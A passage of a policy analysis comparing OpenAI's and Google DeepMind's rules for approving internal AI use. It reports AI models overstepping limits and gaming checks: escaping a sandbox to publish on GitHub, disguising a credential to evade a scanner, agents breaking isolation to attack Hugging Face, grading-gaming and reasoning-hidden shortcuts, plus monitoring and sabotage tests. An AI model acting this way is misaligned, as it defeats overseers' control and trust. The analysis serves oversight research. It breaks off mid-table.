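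The dissent report is the clearest provision for independent challenge in either company's documents. It resembles a "risk case", a document arguing that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have proposed reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. OpenAI's dissent report is narrower, since it tests a particular argument and the training team has to reply. Its author is an OpenAI employee, though, and may hesitate to delay an important training run.

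Outside reviewers could be more independent than employees. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If these assessors could also read the safety documents and dissent reports, they could check whether the training team had really answered the objections. Google DeepMind's framework mentions outside experts but doesn't specifically assign anyone, inside or outside the company, to argue against a safety case.

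## Who approves internal use

After advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether staff may use a model covered by the Preparedness Framework. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides, but the current framework doesn't identify that function.

### OpenAI: the SAG advises, the chief executive decides

The SAG comes in at two points. It first reads the Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, ordering a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the model has crossed one, the SAG then judges the safeguards. OpenAI gives it three options in version 2:

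- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and recommends deployment.
- It asks for more evaluation of the safeguards.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends stronger ones or different conditions for the deployment.

For a coding agent that would launch training experiments by itself, the third option might mean that it can only propose experiments until the monitoring improves. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. None of the options is a flat refusal. The SAG is supposed to offer a way to go ahead even when its finding is negative, and OpenAI doesn't explain what the SAG should do if it can't think of one.

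OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership makes the final decision, accepts any residual risk and can reject the SAG's advice. The safeguards must still be sufficient, so an executive who overruled a finding that they were insufficient would have to conclude that the SAG had misjudged them. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't require the executive to record the reasons.

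Before that stage, the SAG itself approves the threat models behind the thresholds and decides unclear cases about which models the framework covers. For an internal agent, the coverage decision could matter more than the final recommendation, because an agent outside the framework needs no report.

### How independent the SAG is

OpenAI Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the group's recommendation may differ from what most members want.

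OpenAI says the SAG's one-year terms are meant to bring in new people. They also mean that a member who wants to stay needs the approval of the executive whose plans the SAG reviews. OpenAI describes the SAG as cross-functional and wants it to have diverse perspectives, but doesn't reserve seats for people outside research and product teams.

Leadership can also "make decisions without the SAG's participation". OpenAI says this means the SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it, but the wording is broader because it doesn't require a missed deadline or an emergency. Version 2 already has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the SAG handles a report quickly and its chair coordinates with leadership. The clause therefore seems to let the chief executive approve an internal deployment without waiting for the SAG's advice, or even asking for it.

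OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs are stricter on this point, because they would let any one of several senior leaders veto a run. Under version 2, even the whole SAG could not stop staff from using a model after it was trained.

### The board and the two subsidiaries

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

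Under version 2, only the committee can override the chief executive, but this check has two weaknesses for internal use. Leadership doesn't have to tell the committee before an internal deployment begins, or within any set time afterwards. The directors would hear about a public release anyway, but might not hear about a new research agent. Reversal may also come too late. If an agent has spent two months editing training code, withdrawing it doesn't remove its work from the next model.

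OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allocates responsibility differently. In section 6, OpenAI assigns duties to companies in its group:

- OpenAI OpCo LLC has to make sure that OpenAI follows California's law on frontier models.
- OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the company's most capable general-purpose models in the EU and has to follow the EU's code of practice. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

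Section 6 refers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. The Irish directors therefore have an oversight role, but OpenAI doesn't say they must approve anything before staff use a model. Their role in internal research may also be small, since this framework covers internally deployed models only in some cases.

The two documents differ on who controls changes to the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, so the executive bound by the rules can also approve new ones. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which this framework places on the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

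### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

Under Version 2, the SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". That leader's position changed in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety systems and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now twice put its safety organisation under a research lead in less than two years.

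A merger like this can help, because safety staff who work closely with researchers may hear earlier about plans to use a model in new ways. But one executive now answers for both the research that a powerful internal model would speed up and the teams that assess the model's dangers. If the two conflict, Glaese may settle the disagreement without it reaching the SAG.

The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides accept that senior staff handle the work by subject, so they disagree largely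 about whether that still amounts to a team.

Constantin's article argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. That would matter for an agent that is good at both AI research and hacking, because the danger comes from the combination. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is responsible for considering the assessments of these two abilities together, and neither article reports that the SAG has changed.

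### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind did not name a reviewing body in version 1.0 of its framework. The company said it was "exploring internal policies" for alerting relevant bodies when a model reached a warning threshold, and that it would look into how to involve independent third parties.

Version 2.0 was the only version to name the reviewers. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the plan for responding to an alert threshold needed approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three councils:

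- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, which would also review periodically how the company was implementing the framework
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council
- the Google Trust & Compliance Council

This wording still left the choice of approver open. "Such as" allowed other bodies to give the approval, and "and/or" meant that one council might be enough. The councils were also listed as approvers of response plans. For the safety case itself, version 2.0 mentioned only "the appropriate corporate governance body".

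Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was the first to require an approved safety case for some internal uses, but it no longer named the reviewers who give that approval. Version 3.1 added a three-sentence governance section without restoring the names. In it, Google DeepMind describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive", says that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures.

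*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, calls this section of the framework thin. It says readers can't tell who makes which decision, who could stop a deployment, or how the company would escalate and settle disputes between teams. Version 2.0 named the councils as examples, which left room for change. A large company has some reason to want that room, since councils merge and different deployments may need different reviewers.

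### Which body might approve internal use at Google

Other Google publications continued to describe at least two of the councils after version 2.0, which suggests that they still existed. Google DeepMind's undated page *Responsibility & Safety* lists chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. It lists Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, as the leader of the AGI Safety Council. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described the AGI Safety Council as making recommendations on safety measures, which sounds more like advice than approval. In December, three months after version 3.0 dropped the councils' names, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews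 "ethics and safety assessments".

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum may be the best candidate for the body that approves internal use, although none of the frameworks names it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from February, says the forum "approves model releases". Version 3.1 defines internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees", so the forum's authority could extend to them. However, the report discusses the forum in connection with launches of models and products, and doesn't mention internal use. It is therefore unclear whether an engineer who wanted to let a model run training experiments would need approval from the forum, a council or somebody else.

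The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. It is the closest counterpart to OpenAI's board committee, but Google doesn't give it the power to review or reverse a deployment.

It matters which body decides. The Launch Review forum and two of the three councils belong to Google DeepMind, which builds the models and would benefit from faster research. The Trust & Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole and is probably further from the researchers who want to use the model. Unlike earlier versions, version 3.1 refers to "Google" throughout, but that isn't enough to show that the decision has moved to the parent company.

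### The two processes compared

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The CEO or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule the decision | The board | Not stated |
| Independence from research and product teams | Not required; leadership appoints the SAG | Not stated |
| Outside review | Optional | Optional |
| Written reasons | For the SAG's decision | Not required for the decision itself |
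| Staff access | Summary on request, with limits | Not mentioned |
| Raising concerns | Raising Concerns Policy, with a duty to investigate | "Escalation procedures", without details |

OpenAI documents the reports the SAG receives, the group's decision and its reasoning. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its own reasoning for going ahead, though it may redact this. A model that only staff use might not count as a major deployment. At Google DeepMind, the risk assessment and safety case contain the written arguments for a deployment, but the governance function doesn't have to record why it accepted them.

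OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. This check could work better for internal use than for a release, because employees know which models they have been using and could notice if one was deployed against the SAG's advice. But OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information, and a model that does secret AI research is likely to involve a lot of it.

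Any OpenAI employee can also report a suspected violation of the framework, or a problem with how the company applies it, under the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate appropriately and to take corrective action if it substantiates the report. Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent for individual employees and doesn't mention a general Google policy that covers such reports, though Google may well have one.

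A formal route is of little use if employees are afraid to take it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that conduct "considered normal last month" now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. This is one side of a dispute, and much of the letter concerns work with outside experts, not internal complaints. But Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, so at least one of the three had worked on the kind of document that reviewers are supposed to challenge.

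Both frameworks leave outside review to the company's discretion. OpenAI's SAG "may opt" to get independent expert opinions, which are then added to the evidence it reviews. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". Before launching Gemini 3, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but these reviews concerned a model that was about to be released to the public.

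OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessors could bring outsiders closer to internal decisions. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and the company has protocols for their discussions with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that CEO Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The assessors do not replace the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the CEO in approving a deployment.

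### One accountable executive

The main argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that everyone knows who accepted the risk. When a committee decides, each member can assume somebody else examined the weak point, and no one person is responsible after an accident. A chief executive also has the power to act on the advice. Version 2 makes leadership responsible for funding the work on safeguards, so the person who hears that the monitoring is inadequate can pay for better monitoring or delay the deployment. Executives sometimes choose caution. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, although that decision was about a public release.

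However, the CEO has a strong interest in approving internal use, particularly for AI research. A model that speeds up research immediately helps the company compete, while much of the possible harm would fall on other people. If automated research gave one company too much power, the CEO who approved the deployment would be among those who gained it. The CEO can delegate the decision, but version 2 doesn't rule out choosing the head of research, who might want the model even more.

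Accountability also depends on other people finding out what the executive decided. Customers, journalists and regulators can see a public release and ask questions about it, but almost no one outside the board and staff can do the same for internal use, and even they may have to ask before they learn anything. The argument for a single decision-maker is therefore weaker for internal use than for a release. It is weaker still because the same executive appoints the SAG and can act without it.

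Google DeepMind may avoid some of these problems if several people from different parts of the company have to agree, but its framework doesn't establish that they do. The "governance function" could be a council with members from outside the research teams, or a single executive whom outsiders can't identify.

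## What the companies report about their own models

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its CCLs for AI research. Eleven months later, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, it still found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. OpenAI has published figures on how much research its agents complete, but these figures don't measure what its High threshold describes.

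### Gemini 3 Pro's research ability

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies version 3.0 of the framework, which still had two Instrumental Reasoning levels for models that might evade oversight. The results for the levels related to AI research were as follows:

| Level | Main evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | RE-Bench, as a leading indicator | Not reached |
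| ML R&D automation level 1 | RE-Bench score "substantially below" the alert threshold | Not reached |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | Not reached |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Stricter than Level 1 | Not reached |

RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, is a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that require internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five, or 32 hours per task, and usually counted only the best attempt.

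Counting only the best attempt makes a model look better than it usually performs. A model with a 10% chance of reaching a certain score on each attempt has an 81% chance of reaching it at least once in 16. This is still a sensible way to look for dangerous capabilities, and it resembles how a researcher could run many copies and keep the best result. But it only works when someone can tell which result is best. In the Scaling Law Experiment task, the agent can't see its scores, so Google DeepMind averaged them instead.

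Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry tasks. It did about as well as they did on the other tasks.

A model that does poorly on tasks lasting a few hours is almost certainly below automation level 1, because a model at that level can do all the work of a research team.

Google DeepMind's case for ruling out acceleration level 1 is weaker. The company reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to accelerate progress much. But the benchmark's narrowness mainly means that a high score wouldn't prove much. A model could fail these tasks and still save researchers a lot of time on others, such as finding bugs or preparing data. It could also help with a task that it can't finish alone.

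The pace of Google DeepMind's own research would be better evidence, but RE-Bench can be run before researchers start to rely on a model. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. It says it may also run general capability tests after finishing a training run, to help decide whether to run the early warning evaluations. Google DeepMind therefore had some evidence before the release, but this doesn't establish when Google's researchers began to use the model.

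Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the existing test, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was still below the CCL.

Google DeepMind would need a similar second test for AI research once models do well on RE-Bench. A task of several hours is much smaller than the work of a whole team, so a model could pass the alert threshold long before it reached the automation level. Google DeepMind says that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it will label the model accordingly and apply safeguards.

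Google DeepMind didn't estimate the probability of harm from ML R&D numerically. Its threat models include a capable but untrusted assistant that subtly subverts development, and progress too fast for human oversight to keep up. Because it had no historical data on such events, it set the critical capability levels (CCLs) by a general judgment of when stronger safeguards would be necessary. If a model is just below a CCL, that doesn't mean Google DeepMind has measured its risk and found it to be low.

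Since Gemini 3 Pro reached neither ML R&D level, version 3.0 did not require a safety case for its large-scale internal use.

### Sabotage and deception

Google DeepMind also tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could evade oversight, using tests from Phuong and colleagues (2025), who also wrote the safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of scheming. They argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

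In one stealth challenge, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks its work and penalises violations, so the model has to work out when it can break the rules without being penalised. In one situational awareness challenge, the model's settings limit its output so severely that it can't complete its task. It has to notice the limit and change the settings.

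Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on a few situational awareness challenges, but much worse on one stealth challenge. Google DeepMind ran these tests on a slightly earlier version of the model and expected the final version to perform similarly.

Outside testers provided the most direct evidence about internal use by examining whether Gemini 3 Pro could cause catastrophic harm by sabotaging research on its successors while doing autonomous ML R&D. The model was better at such sabotage than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed when it required several complex steps. The testers concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm this way during internal deployment, and Google DeepMind's experts agreed.

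Outside testers also examined how the model tended to behave, partly in scenarios that imitated unmonitored AI research inside a company. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

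This argument depends on the model's lack of ability, so it would not work for a more capable successor with the same inclinations. Version 3.1 has an exemption for models at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL that are very unlikely to have harmful propensities, but Google DeepMind could not easily use it for such a successor and would have to rely on safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats ML R&D and misalignment together under the heading "Loss of Control". It assesses the CCLs and the TCL separately, then gives a "holistic" assessment of the risks from ML R&D. That assessment's first finding is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

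This finding bears more directly on acceleration level 1 than a RE-Bench score does, because it concerns the pace of research, and that level requires AI progress to have accelerated substantially. It implies that Argon is below that level. It is also some evidence against automation level 1, because a model that could already replace Google's research teams would presumably have visibly sped up research. That evidence would be weaker if researchers had only just begun to use the model.

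If Argon is below both levels, version 3.1 doesn't require a safety case for using it to automate research. Staff would need approval for that use if Argon had reached the TCL.

The report also has a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks, which sets out its scope and key assumptions. A separate alignment assessment covers cheating and "overreach", among other things.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's announcement, reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This is reassuring only to the extent that Argon didn't recognise the tests. In rare cases during training, however, the model looked for ways around the task by trying to game its grading.

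Dragan and Popa also describe a mistake relevant to one of Google's main safeguards. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

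Google DeepMind gives monitoring of written reasoning as an example of a safeguard for high-risk internal deployments, so this result matters for the company's research. An automatic monitor of the reasoning would have detected far fewer shortcuts after the penalty and might have reported an improvement.

Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. These are good results, but they might not reveal the problem that Dragan and Popa describe. A model could write clear reasoning that explains most of its answer but leaves out a shortcut that a monitor should catch. For internal use, Google would also need to test whether a model's reasoning mentions shortcuts that the model is known to have taken.

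Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro partly on examples of reasoning that reasoning models had written. In reinforcement learning, it penalised long reasoning but, with minor exceptions, calculated the other rewards without looking at the reasoning. The accidental penalty shows that a policy of calculating rewards this way can fail because of an ordinary error in the training setup. AI agents that write training code could introduce the same error, accidentally or deliberately.

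### Why automating parts of research may not speed up the whole

Google DeepMind's second finding about Argon was that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved. Research overall may still be speeding up only a little, because the parts that AI doesn't speed up take as long as before.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

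1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI speeds up half of the work on a 100-day project fivefold, that half takes 10 days instead of 50. The whole project then takes 60 days, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the project's speed, AI would have to make 62.5% of the work five times as fast. A fivefold acceleration, the figure in OpenAI's Critical threshold, would require AI to speed up at least 80% of the work, and 80% would be enough only if that work then took no time.

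The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Progress could be faster than the formula suggests if researchers run many more of the experiments that AI has made easier, or slower if they are short of computing power.

The formula also suggests that acceleration could come suddenly. If AI does 80% of the work in almost no time, automating half of what remains doubles the speed. A finding of no significant acceleration could therefore soon be out of date, even if each new model automated only a little more of the work than the last. Google DeepMind would need to repeat its assessment often while staff use a model, but in version 3.1 it promises periodic assessments only at the TCL.

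### OpenAI's figures and the High threshold

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's agents have since become much more useful for research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

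OpenAI followed this with figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

These figures don't directly show whether OpenAI's models have reached High, because they are success rates, while the threshold is defined by comparing a model's help with that of a very capable human assistant in 2024.

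A rough calculation shows how the success rate and the benefit might relate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, and needs half an hour to check each result. If the agent completes 46% of the tasks, it saves 13.8 hours of work, and checking all ten results takes 5 hours, so the researcher gains 8.8 hours. At the March success rate, which was half as high, the gain would have been only 1.9 hours, less than a quarter as much.

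A good human engineer might complete nine of the ten tasks, which would save 22 hours after the same amount of checking. On these assumptions, the agent helps about 40% as much as the engineer, which would put it below the High threshold.

The assumptions could easily be wrong in either direction. An agent's failed attempt may still contain useful work, and a researcher with only one human assistant can run dozens of agents at once. But half an hour may be too little to find a subtle mistake in three hours' work. If checking took an hour and a half, the researcher would lose time by using the agent.

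The choice of tasks also affects the success rate. Researchers probably give agents the tasks they think the agents can do, so the success rate across all research tasks might be lower. As the agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, and the success rate would then understate the improvement.

OpenAI's spending on agents suggests that they are already very useful. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is more than many experienced engineers earn. But running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price, and heavy use doesn't prove that the agents help researchers get as much done as an engineer would.

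The name "research intern" fits a model below High, since an intern normally does less than a mid-career engineer. But the name is not a measure of capability, and many copies of an intern-level model working around the clock could help a researcher more than one experienced assistant.

The figures are compatible with OpenAI's models being somewhat below High or already there. They are much less compatible with Critical, because agents that fail more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours are far less capable than a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI could settle whether its models have reached High by measuring how much its researchers accomplish with the agents and comparing this with its records from 2024.

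A High rating for self-improvement might change OpenAI's duties less than one would expect, because its recent models are already rated High in cybersecurity, which brings stricter requirements. The self-improvement rating would matter most for a research model without strong hacking abilities, and for showing how close OpenAI was to Critical.

OpenAI's target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 matters more, because such a model could well meet the Critical threshold in its current framework, version 2, and trigger the halt on further development.

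## How OpenAI applied its rules in 2026

In 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. It reached that level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI has not yet had to apply its Critical rule to self-improvement. In both categories, the rule requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's handling of Astra is still the best test of how its rules work inside the company, because the same rule would apply to self-improvement and because Astra had no customers when OpenAI had to decide what to stop. Most of the decisions therefore concerned training, testing and use by its own staff.

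### Models rated High

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under version 2, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. That month, Fortune reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of not putting these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Nolan (2026) returned to this dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*.

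The wording of version 2 allows this reply, but without a threshold for long-range autonomy, outsiders could not check whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that capability.

By the summer, OpenAI could no longer have said that none of its models worked alone for long, because its staff had been using one designed to do so. The deployment was limited and monitored, and OpenAI paused access to the model after seeing failures that its tests had not captured. It described two of these failures in July.

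The first happened while the model was doing AI research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox, and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. The harm was small, but the incident shows how a model can release a company's research in a way the company can't undo.

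In the second case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt because the attempt contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it did so to get past the scanner. A monitor that checked each action separately could have missed this, because each step looked acceptable by itself.

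OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. In one of those, the model had tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The attempt failed, but "low severity" seems a lenient rating for an attempt to get into colleagues' work.

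OpenAI did not say how it rated this model under the Preparedness Framework. The deployment was limited, so the clause on large-scale internal deployment might not have applied anyway. OpenAI paused access because of what the model did, without waiting for it to reach a threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got around the isolation, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

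日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises OpenAI's investigation. Most of the activity OpenAI investigated came from a research model that it did not plan to release, similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used an internal software service as a message board and a route to the internet. On 4 July the service became unstable and stopped working, and the next day OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident.

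In August, METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, whereas early news reports had said they were trying to steal the answers. Trying to learn the scoring method is less like ordinary cheating and harder to prevent by guarding an answer key. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it.

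No monitor was running on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools.

The clause on internal deployment in version 2 has the same gap. Running 1,200 agents is certainly large in scale, but this was an evaluation, and OpenAI probably would not have counted a test as a deployment. Google DeepMind's approval rule would not clearly have covered the test either, since it exempts further development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also revealed cases in which models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations.

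After retrospective tests, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company had a good reason to reduce safeguards for the test, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But the sandbox, which was then almost the only barrier left, failed to contain the agents.

### Whether the July models were already Critical

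Several outside experts thought the break-in showed that OpenAI already had a Critical model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for entire cyberattacks against well-protected targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

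Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical under a plain reading of the framework. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

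Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first condition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the agents had exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI could also point to the word "many", because a break-in at a handful of companies doesn't show that a model could break into many critical systems.

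The experts had a stronger case under the second condition. The agents worked for days and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had given them even that goal. OpenAI could still have argued that the targets were not well protected or that the strategy was not new, since version 2 doesn't define either term. It could also have questioned whether an attack by 700 cooperating agents shows what "a model" can do, but that argument would be weak because OpenAI's own researchers use agents in large groups.

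OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Johnson also returned to the February dispute, saying that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". His question points to the weakness of OpenAI's February position, which required the safeguards only once the company had recognised a model's autonomy. Pachocki's later explanation suggests that OpenAI recognised this model's autonomy too late.

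In August, OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September, it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical. The July research model was therefore never rated Critical, and OpenAI did not explain why in either announcement.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and test results from the previous few days. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

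Inside the company, OpenAI introduced stricter security controls, paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), members of OpenAI's technical staff had said at a security conference that week that the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security.

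Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

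OpenAI based the designation on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

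OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a designation, even though hacking is relatively easy to test because an attack either works or it doesn't. OpenAI would probably need longer to decide whether a model was Critical in self-improvement, particularly under the indicator that depends on several months of faster progress. The precautions it took while undecided would then matter more than the rule that applies after a designation.

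### Whether development halted

OpenAI stopped some of its work at several points in 2026, but for different reasons and never all of it.

| What stopped | When | What continued or resumed |
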